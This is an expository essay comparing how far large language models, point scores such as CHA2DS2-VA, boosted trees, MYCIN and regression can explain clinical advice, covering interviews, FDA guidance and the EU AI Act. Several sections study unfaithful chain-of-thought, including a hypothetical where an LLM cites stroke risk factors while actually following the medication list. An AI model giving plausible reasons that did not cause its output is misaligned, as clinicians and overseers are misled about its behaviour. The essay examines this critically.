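# How far large language models can be explained, compared with interpretable clinical tools and other non-neural models

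## What counts as an explanation of a clinical prediction

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or advice for a decision. Much of it uses rules, point scores and regression formulas, and a doctor can check by hand how any of these reached its result. In the last few years, many clinicians have also started to consult large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained on text that produce their answers one word-piece at a time. An LLM will give reasons for its advice in fluent prose when asked. Whether those reasons explain the advice depends on which of several meanings of "explain" is used.

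### One patient and five tools

A hypothetical 76-year-old woman has atrial fibrillation, hypertension and diabetes. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that lets clots form in the heart, and these can travel to the brain. Rienstra, Tzeis and colleagues (2024), in *Spotlight on the 2024 ESC/EACTS management of atrial fibrillation guidelines*, report that patients without suitable treatment have five times the usual risk of ischaemic stroke (a stroke from a blocked artery). Anticoagulants, drugs that slow clotting, reduce that risk but increase bleeding. Five tools all advise an anticoagulant for this woman, and her doctor wants to know why.

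The simplest tool is a rule, such as advising an anticoagulant for anyone who has atrial fibrillation and is 75 or older. The patient in this example meets both conditions, which fully explains the advice. A point score is almost as easy to explain. European guidelines recommend the CHA₂DS₂-VA score where no locally validated score exists. It gives points for heart failure, hypertension, age, diabetes, vascular disease and earlier strokes or clots. The guidelines advise anticoagulation at 2 points or more, and the patient has 4. Her doctor can also see what would have changed the advice. Her age alone gives her 2 points, so the advice would be the same even if her diabetes diagnosis turned out to be a laboratory error.

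A boosted-tree model adds up the outputs of many decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the patient that ends in a prediction. Hsu, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Independent Recurrent Networks for Forecasting Stroke in Atrial Fibrillation*, trained a boosted-tree model on 40 items from hospital records. It predicts which patients will have a stroke, or a brief stroke-like episode called a transient ischaemic attack, within a year of their first atrial fibrillation. For the 76-year-old, the doctor would get a risk score without reasons, and would need a separate method, run on the model afterwards, to get them. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models for predicting stroke*, applied such a method, called SHAP, to another boosted-tree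 model. SHAP gives each input a number for its share in the prediction. NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, had the largest share overall. That model would not apply to the 76-year-old woman, because it covers only patients with a CHA₂DS₂-VA score of 0 or 1.

With a deep network, the doctor starts in the same position. The network passes the inputs through layers of arithmetic with a great many weights and outputs a probability. The review *Machine Learning and Arrhythmia* describes one such network for predicting stroke in atrial fibrillation, with 48 inputs from Korean insurance records. Design can help a little. Hsu and colleagues also built a network that processes each input in its own small network and then adds up the contributions. The doctor could see how much kidney function raised or lowered the woman's predicted risk, but not how the small network for kidney function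 calculated that amount.

The LLM is the only one of the five that would answer the doctor in words. *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* (Landon, Savage and colleagues, 2025) tested six systems on the case of a similar woman, a 72-year-old with atrial fibrillation, hypertension, diabetes and an earlier transient ischaemic attack who was recovering from a bleeding ulcer. The prompt included the question "What would you do and why?" GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenEvidence (a system specialised in medicine) mostly favoured restarting her anticoagulant before she went home, while GPT-o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 mostly favoured waiting. The answers for restarting stressed that the doctors had stopped the bleeding, and the answers for waiting stressed that the ulcer still had to heal. GPT-o1 and Grok 3 each reversed their advice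 in two of five runs of the identical prompt. The split doesn't count heavily against the models, since all six date from early 2025 or before and the researchers picked the case because doctors disagree about it too, but it does show that a sensible reason was available for either answer.

### Non-neural does not mean interpretable

An interpretable model is one whose form lets a person follow how the inputs produce the output. Boosted trees do not meet this definition, even though they are not neural networks. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a strict version of interpretability called simulatability, which requires that a person be able to take the inputs and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. The stroke score and a single small tree both meet this standard, since a person can work through either in under a minute.

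A model made of hundreds of decision trees does not count as an explanation, because it contains too many questions to follow, even though each one is easy to read. Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025), in *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, fitted a single tree to survey data on household income and could state all of it in four sentences, one for each path from top to bottom. They then fitted a boosted model of 500 trees, each up to six questions deep. Six yes-or-no questions allow 64 endings, so the full model could take up to 32,000 sentences to state. Only one path in each tree applies to any one person, but that still leaves 500 sentences with as many as six conditions each. Random forests have the same problem, since a forest typically consists of many deep trees, each grown on its own random resample of the data (*Beyond Point Prediction*, 2026). The statistician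 Leo Breiman, whom Liu and colleagues quote, graded random forests A+ as predictors and F on interpretability.

Lipton argued that no family of models is inherently interpretable. A long rule list, a deep tree or a linear model with thousands of terms could, he argued, be harder to follow than a compact neural network. That seems right, so we can't tell whether a regression is interpretable without looking at it.

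Post-hoc explanation uses a separate method to account for a prediction after a model that nobody can follow has made it. SHAP, for example, produces an attribution, which gives each input a number. *Role of artificial intelligence in ICU therapeutic decision-making for severe infections* describes another approach, which is to train a simpler model to imitate the complicated one and read the simpler one instead. This approach can be hard to distinguish from using an interpretable model. Liu and colleagues reduced their 500 trees to ten rules, which accounted for 50% of the variation in income in new data, against 55% for the 500 trees and 28% for the single tree. The ten rules would be an interpretable model if someone used them in place of the trees, but a post-hoc explanation if someone kept using the trees and looked at the rules for reasons. In the second case, the rules and the trees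 would give different predictions for some people.

### How an LLM arrives at an answer

The software around an LLM first cuts the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Those numbers pass through many layers of arithmetic, which use weights, often billions of them, fixed during training. At each layer, the numbers for one token take in information from the tokens before it. The result is a probability, for every token in the vocabulary, that it will come next. The software picks one, usually with some element of chance, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. So "anticoagulant" appears in the advice about the 76-year-old because its tokens were probable continuations of the text so far. The network may or may not have computed anything like a stroke score on the way. Landon and colleagues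 attribute the reversals between identical runs to the element of chance, and a doctor who saw only one run would have had no sign of it.

Most current LLMs can write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before or with the answer, either because the user asks for them or because training has rewarded it. For the 76-year-old, the chain of thought might note her atrial fibrillation, count two points for age and one each for hypertension and diabetes, and conclude that she needs an anticoagulant. It would look just like the doctor's own sum. But the same token-by-token process produces both the steps and the answer. The network computes each new token from the text so far, including any steps already written, so the steps can affect the answer. They don't necessarily do so, because the network may already have been likely to answer "anticoagulant" before it wrote the first step.

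Researchers often overlook the possibility that a model's chain of thought doesn't accurately describe how it reached its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025, sorting them with GPT-4o and checking the medical ones manually. In 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI, a method or a safety argument depended on the chain of thought being a true account of the model's computation.

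### Four things a doctor may be asking

A doctor who asks "why?" about the advice may want to know how the model works in general. For the stroke score, the list of points fully answers that question. For the boosted trees, a ranking of the inputs across all patients answers it partly. *An Explainable Fuzzy Framework for Assessing Preeclampsia Classification* uses the common terms "global" for explanations of this kind and "local" for explanations of a single prediction. The description of tokens and probabilities above is also global, and it is little help to a doctor treating a particular patient because it applies equally to every answer an LLM produces.

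Or the doctor may want to know why the model gave this output for this woman. That question is about cause and effect inside the software, and an answer has consequences that someone can check. If hypertension drove the advice, deleting hypertension from her record should weaken or change the advice.

The question of what medical evidence supports the output is about medicine. Here the answer would be the studies showing that anticoagulants prevent strokes in atrial fibrillation, and the guidelines based on them. That answer doesn't depend on where the advice came from, and would be the same if the doctor had tossed a coin. LLMs are good at summarizing such evidence, so someone who asks one why it gave an output can easily mistake the summary for information about the model. In a definition quoted in *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), Camburu warns against this confusion, noting that good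 arguments for solving the task are independent of how the model made its decision.

Finally, the doctor may want to know whether the output is right, which requires data on what happened to patients rather than an explanation. Accuracy is usually summarized by the AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In a registry of 21,260 people with atrial fibrillation, *Stroke risk stratifications according to CHA2DS2-VASc vs. CHA2DS2-VA* found an AUROC of about 0.64 for both the stroke score and its predecessor in predicting clots that block an artery. So a tool can be completely transparent and only modestly accurate. The network of Hsu and colleagues, which gives a separate contribution for each item, scored 0.764 at the hospital where they built it and 0.646 at a sister hospital, though the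 contributions were equally available at both. Even a good estimate of stroke risk doesn't determine whether to recommend the drug, since a woman who bleeds easily might do better without it.

### Faithful and plausible

Most of the trouble with explaining LLMs comes from confusing a request for the model's reasons with a request for medical evidence. The terms "faithful" and "plausible" help to separate the two. A faithful explanation correctly identifies what caused the model's output, while a plausible one convinces the reader, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg drew this distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) and added that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when people act on it with legal consequences. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they noted that an explanation can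 be plausible even when the model is wrong.

Suppose an LLM recommends an anticoagulant for the 76-year-old and cites her age, hypertension and diabetes. Suppose the real reason, though, was that her medication list already included the anticoagulant apixaban, and the model tends to recommend whatever a patient is taking. The explanation is plausible, its medical statements are correct, and the advice is good. But if another patient had apixaban listed by mistake, a doctor who believed the explanation would expect the model to weigh stroke risk and catch the error. Instead, the model would repeat the error. A faithful explanation, "because she already takes it", would have sounded much worse, but it would have let the doctor predict that failure.

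Barez and colleagues require a faithful account to identify all the causally important factors and describe correctly how they relate to one another. They do not require it to report every internal calculation, which no readable text could do.

### Differences in usage

The literature does not use "explainability" and "interpretability" consistently. Barez and colleagues use both terms for how feasible it is to get faithful explanations of a model. In *Explainability in the age of large language models for healthcare*, Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu (2025) define interpretability as how well the behaviour of the inputs accounts for the predictions, and explainability as the ability to understand decisions "and not just interpret" them. *Explainable artificial intelligence in pancreatic cancer prediction* reserves "interpretable" for models whose internal structure people can understand without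 extra tools. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* reports a nearly opposite distinction, in which explainability covers the model's internal logic. Gao and colleagues use "interpretable" in their title, but they added SHAP because they regarded their models as black boxes.

Here, a model is "interpretable" only if a person can follow the model's own form, so the boosted trees of Gao and colleagues count as a model with a post-hoc explanation. An "explanation" is any account of an output, good or bad. It is "faithful" if it accurately describes what caused the output. Mesinovic and colleagues use the word differently. They suggest a faithfulness metric that would test whether an LLM's reasons for choosing a blood-pressure drug agree with clinical guidelines. That test is worth running, but it measures agreement with accepted medicine, and an LLM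 could pass it with reasons that had no part in its choice.

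## Why clinicians ask for reasons: arguments, interviews and law

The argument for decision support that shows its reasoning usually starts from a doctor's duties. A doctor must catch the tool's errors about the patient at hand, answer for the decision, discuss it with the patient, and notice if the tool treats some groups worse than others. Each duty is supposed to require access to the tool's reasons, but some require it much more than others.

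### Do the doctor's duties require reasons?

The clearest benefit of a readable tool is that it helps people catch errors. Suppose the 76-year-old with atrial fibrillation has had two serious bleeds. Her doctor can see that the stroke score has no item for bleeding, and so knows to weigh the bleeds separately. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes the same point about COMPAS, a commercial tool used in courts to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is. Judges have to account for that themselves, and Rudin thinks many of them may not know this.

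A short list of inputs also leaves less room for data-entry errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries, and Rudin points out that if people mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all forms will contain an error (about 73%). At the same error rate, about 6% of forms would contain an error for the stroke score, which uses six facts.

An LLM's written reasons may not give the same protection. They may omit the input that mattered, and a doctor may miss the mistakes they do contain. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, by the physician Ashoo (2026), describes two studies. In one, from September 2026, junior clinicians reviewed medical information from GPT-4o in simulated encounters. They caught 15.8% of the statements that the model had made up, and did no better when the stakes were higher. The other was a randomised trial from April 2026 among physicians who had taken 20 hours of training in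 AI literacy. Those who saw error-prone LLM advice were 76% accurate, against 90% in the control group. The first study tested junior clinicians on an old model, so it is a poor guide to how a consultant would do with a current one, but doctors who read an LLM's reasons won't necessarily catch the errors.

In April 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, declared the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI". According to Ashoo, the Federation also accepted that physicians may be unable to say exactly how a complex system reached its recommendation, but still expects them to justify their decisions. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* argues that people can only challenge an outcome if someone can explain the rationale for it. That seems right, but in medicine they need the doctor's rationale. A doctor who prescribes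 an anticoagulant can defend the choice with the patient's risk factors and the trials, regardless of what the software computed. This is harder when the doctor has no independent grounds. If an opaque tool flags a patient who looks well as being at high risk of sepsis, a doctor who acts on the warning has only the tool's track record to justify the decision.

Clinicians also need some understanding of a model's output to discuss it with the patient. Mesinovic and colleagues quote the view that clinicians need a sufficient grasp of the medically relevant factors behind the output, even when it is only advice. But the 76-year-old most needs to hear how likely a stroke and a serious bleed are with and without the drug, and a tool could give those risks without any reasons. Reasons matter more when the tool gives a recommendation instead of the risks, because any recommendation assumes some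 trade-off between strokes and bleeds. The European threshold of 2 points is public, so a woman who fears a bleed more than a stroke can reject it, but an LLM's advice may not include the trade-off behind it.

Reasons help least with noticing bias, which is mostly a pattern across patients. Even with perfect reasons for one woman's recommendation, a doctor can't tell whether the tool recommends too little treatment for women in general. That requires comparing recommendations across many patients. *Ethical Implications of the Use of Language Analysis Technologies* describes a deep network that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays and did well until researchers tested it on outside data. The test exposed its reliance on traces of the X-ray machine that an intensive care unit used for its mostly high-risk patients. A readable model does help once people suspect a particular bias, because they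 can argue about it openly. For example, the predecessor of the stroke score visibly gave women a point for their sex, and the 2024 European guidelines dropped that point.

### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

In a 2019 journal article, Rudin goes beyond asking for reasons and argues that, for high-stakes decisions, people should use interpretable models from the start instead of building opaque models and explaining them afterwards.

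Much of her argument concerns post-hoc explanations. An explanation that matched an opaque model completely would make the original model unnecessary, so any explanation of such a model must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the rest, and the user can't tell which those are. Even an explanation that reproduces the predictions can get the reasons wrong. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that used race could imitate one that didn't. An explanation can also be accurate but uninformative. Rudin shows maps of the parts of an image a classifier used, which are nearly identical for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". In 2021, Marzyeh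 Ghassemi and colleagues raised similar objections to post-hoc explanations in medicine.

The claim that explanations must be wrong holds for a second model built to approximate the first, but not for all explanations. A narrow statement such as "without the hypertension, the predicted risk would have fallen below the threshold" can be exactly true while leaving out most of how the model works. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues in a related reply that even approximations can improve users' working understanding of a system and help clinicians justify their decisions.

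*No silver bullet* argues that people can't reliably read correct and concise reasons off interpretable models either. For example, the path through a decision tree may list five conditions when two of them were enough to determine the prediction. This problem is smaller than the one Rudin describes, because a computer can quickly work out which conditions mattered in a tree or a rule list, as *No silver bullet* also shows.

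Rudin's advice also depends on an interpretable model being available. She denies that opaque models are generally more accurate on structured data with meaningful variables, and she says she has never encountered a high-stakes application that needed an opaque model. Stroke prediction fits her argument well, and a hospital that accepts her argument has little reason to estimate stroke risk with an LLM. But no point score is available to a doctor who pastes in four pages of notes and asks what to do about anticoagulation after a bleeding ulcer.

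### London's case for validation

The philosopher Alex John London takes nearly the opposite view. In *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, he complained that professionals overestimate their own ability at diagnosis and prediction and undervalue statistical methods. In a later essay, published in early 2019, he asked whether medicine itself meets the standard that critics set for opaque software. The essay doesn't discuss Rudin's paper, but it can be read as a reply.

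Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century and are still unsure why it works. But convincing explanations have done a lot of harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would make cancer less likely to return, until trials showed the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. More of them developed cancer than in the comparison group, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

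London concludes that where medical knowledge of causes is poor, careful evidence that a tool works matters more than an account of how it works. He calls it a "lethal prejudice" to prefer simpler models in every case without proof that patients gain something in return for the lost accuracy. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* reports that Watson and colleagues similarly hold that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque.

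Both sides can cite the same well-known case. Rich Caruana and colleagues reported that a neural network predicted death from pneumonia better than the alternatives but ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Hospitals typically sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment kept more of them alive. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model in which they could see the weight on asthma and change it. London answers that the network was correct about who dies under usual care, and that the error would be using it to decide who needs intensive care.

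He is right about that, but someone still has to discover that the data don't measure what the doctor needs to know. Checking the network against more records from the same hospitals would not have revealed this, because the network was accurate on those records. A trial might have revealed it, but only after some patients with asthma had gone without intensive care, whereas reading the weight on asthma takes much less work and puts no patients at risk.

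London's argument also supports LLMs less than it first seems to. He would restrict each system to tasks on which it has been shown to be accurate, much as a drug has approved uses. He also wants trials against standard care before deployment and regular checks afterwards. A stroke model could meet those conditions. They are harder for a general-purpose LLM to meet, because it takes any question and its accuracy on atrial fibrillation is little evidence of its accuracy on sepsis. Every lithium tablet also contains the same substance, whereas Landon and colleagues found that an LLM can reverse its advice between identical runs.

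Much of the disagreement between Rudin and London is over the factual question of whether the opaque model is more accurate at the task. If it isn't, London's charge of prejudice has no basis.

### Doctors' reasons may be after-the-fact accounts too

London adds that human decisions are often interpretable only in the sense that people can rationalise them afterwards. Many rationalisations may fit the same decision, and none of them may give the doctor's actual reason. An experienced clinician who adjusts a treatment for a frail patient draws on associations that colleagues can't inspect.

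If so, it would be inconsistent to reject an LLM merely because its stated reasons may not be the cause of its advice. Colleagues can still judge those reasons as an argument, just as they can judge a doctor's. But the two may still deserve different levels of trust. A doctor can lose their licence and can be held to the same reasons next week. Doctors also make different mistakes from one another, whereas thousands of them may consult the same LLM and receive the same mistake. Medicine also checks doctors' decisions through second opinions, case reviews and audits, partly because doctors' stated reasons may not be what led to their advice.

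### What clinicians say they want

*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* defends interpretability on more practical grounds. Clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate opaque one, and the paper treats that preference as a reason to build interpretable systems. Interviews give some idea of what clinicians prefer.

Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands between August and November 2024, for 30 to 60 minutes each. Every participant looked at three formats for documenting an AI model, filled in for a Bayesian network, which links variables by probabilities and is easier to follow than a deep network. The clinicians wanted to know which patients' data the model was trained on, so they could judge whether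 it applied to their own patients. They also wanted performance figures with clinical meaning and specific warnings about misuse. In one example of misuse from the paper, researchers used a breast cancer tool to guide the choice of first treatment, although it was built to estimate the risk of recurrence in patients who had already completed treatment.

Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same 16 interviews in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, published in November. They first sorted the material by the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, then regrouped it into themes and interpreted those with concepts from the sociology of science. Clinicians cared more about how to interpret an output and act on it than about the model's inner workings, while the experts focused on performance metrics and technical settings. One clinician said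 that doctors won't have to understand everything. Another wanted something like the phased trials that drugs go through, which is close to London's position.

One clinician described entering an age of 70 for an unusually fit 80-year-old to see how the prediction changed. This is a small perturbation test, which changes an input and records the effect on the output. The clinician learns something true about the model, even if the prediction for a 70-year-old is wrong for this patient.

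The sample is small and probably enthusiastic. Only 8 of the 26 invited clinicians took part. All eight worked in academic or specialised centres, and only one had professional experience with generative AI. The interviewer asked what information they would like, a question likely to elicit requests for information. Stated preferences can't show whether clinicians would read what they ask for, or whether reading it would improve their decisions. A doctor may want an explanation that then makes a wrong answer more convincing. A lack of interest in the inner workings also doesn't show that they are unimportant, since a clinician who has never heard of the asthma problem has no reason to ask about it.

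Most of the clinicians said they lacked the expertise or resources to assess an AI system themselves. They relied on developers and institutional reviewers, and some wanted clearer rules.

### The American test of independent review

In the United States, whether a tool is legally a medical device depends partly on whether a doctor can check the basis for its advice. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes decision support software from the definition of a device if it meets four conditions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets them in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work from medical information, such as diagnoses and guidelines, and it must support a professional's judgement without directing it. It must also enable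 the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that he or she doesn't rely primarily on them. Software that fails a condition is still legal, but the FDA can regulate it as a device.

The FDA recommends that makers meet the last condition by identifying the intended patients and the required inputs, and by describing in plain language the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. The output should include relevant facts about the patient and flag missing data. The FDA adds that it helps if professionals can see how the logic applied to a patient, for example how that person's data match the criteria in a guideline, but it does not ask for a trace of the computation.

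Software for urgent decisions fails the test because clinicians don't have time to review its recommendations. A tool that predicts future cardiovascular events from blood pressure, smoking and similar factors may escape regulation, but the FDA would regulate the same tool if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), from the law firm Covington, notes that the agency still hasn't settled when a decision counts as time-critical. The FDA's concern here is automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions, for which it cites a single conference paper from 2004. The 2026 trial that Ashoo describes is better evidence, but it also casts doubt on the FDA's test. Access to standard medical resources made no difference to the physicians' automation bias, so being able to review a recommendation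 may not be enough to prevent it.

Covington also lists AI among the subjects the guidance does not address. At an online meeting on 11 March 2026, FDA official Aneesh Deoras answered a question about LLMs (transcript in FDA, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026). He said that LLM-enabled software may meet the condition if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis for its recommendations. This leaves open what would be sufficient.

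Suppose an LLM recommends an anticoagulant for the 76-year-old, lists her four points and links to the guideline. Her doctor can check all of this in a minute or two. The doctor would then have independent grounds for the prescription, even if the LLM had actually based its recommendation on the apixaban already on her medication list. On this reading, the test requires a medically sound rationale but not a faithful one. However, the FDA also wants makers to identify the inputs behind a recommendation and show how the logic applied to the patient. A rationale that left out the medication list would do neither. The maker would also still have to provide the account of data and validation.

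Many rationales would take longer to check. Ashoo cites a 2026 study of medical assessments by GPT-5, o3-mini and GPT-3.5 in which the rate of support from evidence was only 60% to 65%. All three models are older than the best current systems. Even when every citation is sound, the conclusion may not follow from the cited studies or may not suit the patient. Ashoo asks what work the LLM has saved if the doctor must read the studies and rebuild the argument to check this.

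### European duties and their dates

The European Union's AI Act contains duties of transparency and explanation, but the ones that matter most for clinical tools don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, amended the Act to postpone the main duties for "high-risk" systems, and the changes took effect three days later. The postponed duties include Article 13, which requires enough transparency for the people using a system to interpret its output, and Article 14, on human oversight. The *National Law Review* reports that the duties for the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028.

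The Act's general transparency duties kept their start date of 2 August 2026, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. These duties mostly concern telling people they are dealing with an AI system and marking generated content, so they don't oblige anyone to give reasons for medical advice.

*Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, part of the EU AI Act, gives patients a right to an explanation of some decisions. The decision must rest on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, have legal or similarly significant effects, and in the patient's view harm their health, safety or rights. The organisation using the system, such as a hospital, must explain the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision itself. Annex III includes the triage of emergency patients, but not a stroke-risk tool that is high-risk only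 because it is a medical device. The research programme AlgoSoc points out that the right matters only where EU data protection law doesn't already entitle the person to an explanation.

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because it is not among the postponed provisions in the amended timetable that EduVerse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces. However, the rules that classify systems as high-risk are postponed, so it is doubtful that a patient could rely on the right before December 2027.

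An LLM's written rationale could supply some of the main elements of a decision if the doctor checked those reasons and acted on them. It is much weaker as an account of the system's role. A hospital could truthfully tell a patient that her doctor consulted an LLM and agreed with its advice, and give the doctor's medical reasons for agreeing. But if it presented the LLM's text as the reason *the system* gave that advice, it would be claiming something it could not know from the text alone.

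## What can be read directly from rules, scores and additive models

With some older kinds of software, a hospital could tell a patient the actual basis for the system's advice. Stanford researchers built MYCIN in the 1970s to identify the bacteria causing serious infections and recommend antibiotics. It recorded every rule it tried and whether the rule succeeded, and its explanations were extracts from that record.

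### MYCIN's answers to "why" and "how"

Each MYCIN rule has conditions, a conclusion, and a number for how strongly the conditions support the conclusion. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives the example of a rule for the bacterium Neisseria. Its conditions are that the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and round, its conclusion is that the organism is Neisseria, and its number is 0.8 out of 1, which means strong evidence.

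MYCIN worked backwards from its goal. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules that could settle the identity, then tried to establish what those rules required, asking the doctor questions along the way. In one sample consultation, the fifteenth question was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. When the doctor typed WHY, MYCIN displayed the rule it was trying and a message that the answer would help determine the organism's category. It had already established three of the rule's conditions, including that the organism was gram-negative and rod-shaped. If the infection came from outside the hospital, the rule would give strong evidence for the bacterial family Enterobacteriaceae. When the doctor typed WHY again, MYCIN displayed the next rule in the chain, which used the category to work out the identity.

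Doctors could use the HOW command to trace a conclusion back to its source. When the doctor asked for MYCIN's basis for classing the organism as gram-negative, the program displayed the doctor's own answer to question 11. Doctors could also ask why a possibility had been rejected. Streptococcus was rejected because the only rule that could have identified it required a round organism.

These explanations are faithful, since the rule on the screen is the one the program used. In *From assistant to collaborator*, a review of AI in kidney care, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026) say the defining feature of rule-based systems is that the rules fully determine the behaviour. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the WHY command grew out of a debugging command that showed programmers the current rule in computer code. The team translated the rules into English and extended the command,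 partly so that doctors would accept the program.

MYCIN was much worse at explaining the medicine. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, discovered this when he tried to teach medical students from its rules. One rule was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under 8. The drug settles in growing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth, but the program contained nothing about bones or teeth, so a student who asked for the reason could only get the rule back. Some of MYCIN's behaviour had no medical reason. It tried the rules for a given goal in the order people had entered them, and this often determined which question it asked first.

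An LLM has almost the opposite strengths. It can explain at length how tetracycline affects teeth, but that explanation may have played no part in producing its advice.

### The stroke score, item by item

The stroke score is a sum of points rather than a chain of rules. The table shows the calculation for the 76-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation, hypertension and diabetes, under both the older CHA₂DS₂-VASc score and the CHA₂DS₂-VA score that replaced it in the European guidelines.

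| Item | Points available | Her points, CHA₂DS₂-VASc | Her points, CHA₂DS₂-VA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hypertension | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Age 75 or over | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Diabetes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Earlier stroke, brief stroke-like episode or arterial clot | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Vascular disease | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Age 65 to 74 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Female sex | 1 | 1 | not in the score |
| **Total** | | **5** | **4** |

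She loses a point, but her treatment doesn't change because she is two points above the treatment threshold under both the previous and new guidelines. The European Society of Cardiology (ESC, 2024) points out that earlier guidelines set different thresholds for women and men, which cancelled out the point for sex. Its previous guideline recommended an anticoagulant from 3 points for women and from 2 for men, and the new one recommends it from 2 points for everyone.

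The change looks more important for a few women. Clua-Espuny, Panisello-Tafalla and colleagues (2025), in *Stroke Risk Stratification in Incident Atrial Fibrillation*, calculated both scores for 3,370 Spanish patients with newly diagnosed atrial fibrillation. Without the point for sex, 46 women (3.2% of the women) fell below 2. Everyone in the study was at least 65, so from the table, these women must have been aged 65 to 74 with nothing else on the list. But the 3.2% comes from applying a cut-off of 2 to both scores, and earlier European guidelines did not use that cut-off for women. Under the new guideline, doctors should still consider an anticoagulant at 1 point.

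Researchers disagree about whether the CHA2DS2-VASc score should have included a point for female sex. In *Refining the CHA2DS2VASc risk stratification scheme*, Yoshimura, Providencia and colleagues trace the point to evidence from the early 2000s and note that women's extra risk shrank between 2007 and 2018 until it was no longer statistically significant. The review *Stroke prevention in atrial fibrillation* objects that women still have more strokes after adjustment for other risk factors, and that the new recommendation to drop the point rests on expert consensus. A cardiologist who agrees with the review can add the point back by hand.

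The list also shows clearly how crude the score is. Stroke risk rises gradually with age, but the score adds a point at age 75, a cutoff the ESC defends as practical. The list also omits kidney disease and cancer, which are both linked to stroke.

### Weights, odds and probabilities

A total of 4 points is not a probability. Logistic regression, the standard formula for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, does produce one. It uses the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and adds up terms on the scale of their logarithm:

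log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ

Here p is the predicted probability and each x is a fact about the patient, such as 1 for diabetes and 0 for no diabetes. Each β is a weight estimated from past patients, and β₀ is the starting value. If the weight for diabetes is 0.4, diabetes adds exactly 0.4 to the log-odds of every patient who has it, whatever other conditions they have. In a regression, each fact's contribution to the log-odds is its term in the equation, whereas boosted trees need a separate method, such as SHAP, to assign contributions.

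The shares are exact only for the log-odds. If a patient's risk starts at 10%, a log-odds of about −2.2, a term worth 1, such as fever, raises the risk to 23%, and another term worth 1 raises it to 45%. Each term multiplies the odds by about 2.7, but the first seems to add 13 percentage points and the second 22. Adding the terms in the other order would swap these figures. So even in an additive model, there is no single answer to how much of the 45% comes from the fever.

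Few doctors want to work with logarithms at the bedside. *Performance, Recalibration, and Implementation of In-Hospital Mortality Prediction Models for Myocardial Infarction* (Xing, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual solution, a nomogram, which is a chart that turns each weight into a scale of points. A computer can also search directly for a short list of items with small whole-number points that fits the data as well as possible. These sparse scores are as easy to use as the stroke score, and they don't need their weights rounded afterwards, a step that can reduce accuracy. A short decision tree requires no addition. The doctor follows one path of yes-or-no answers, and the conditions along it account for the prediction, though some may be unnecessary.

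### Curves that a clinician can read and edit

Plain logistic regression gives each measurement a straight line. A rise in temperature from 37°C to 38°C counts exactly as much as a rise from 40°C to 41°C, which is medically absurd. A generalized additive model replaces the lines with curves. The version that explainable boosting machines use also allows some pairs of variables to act together:

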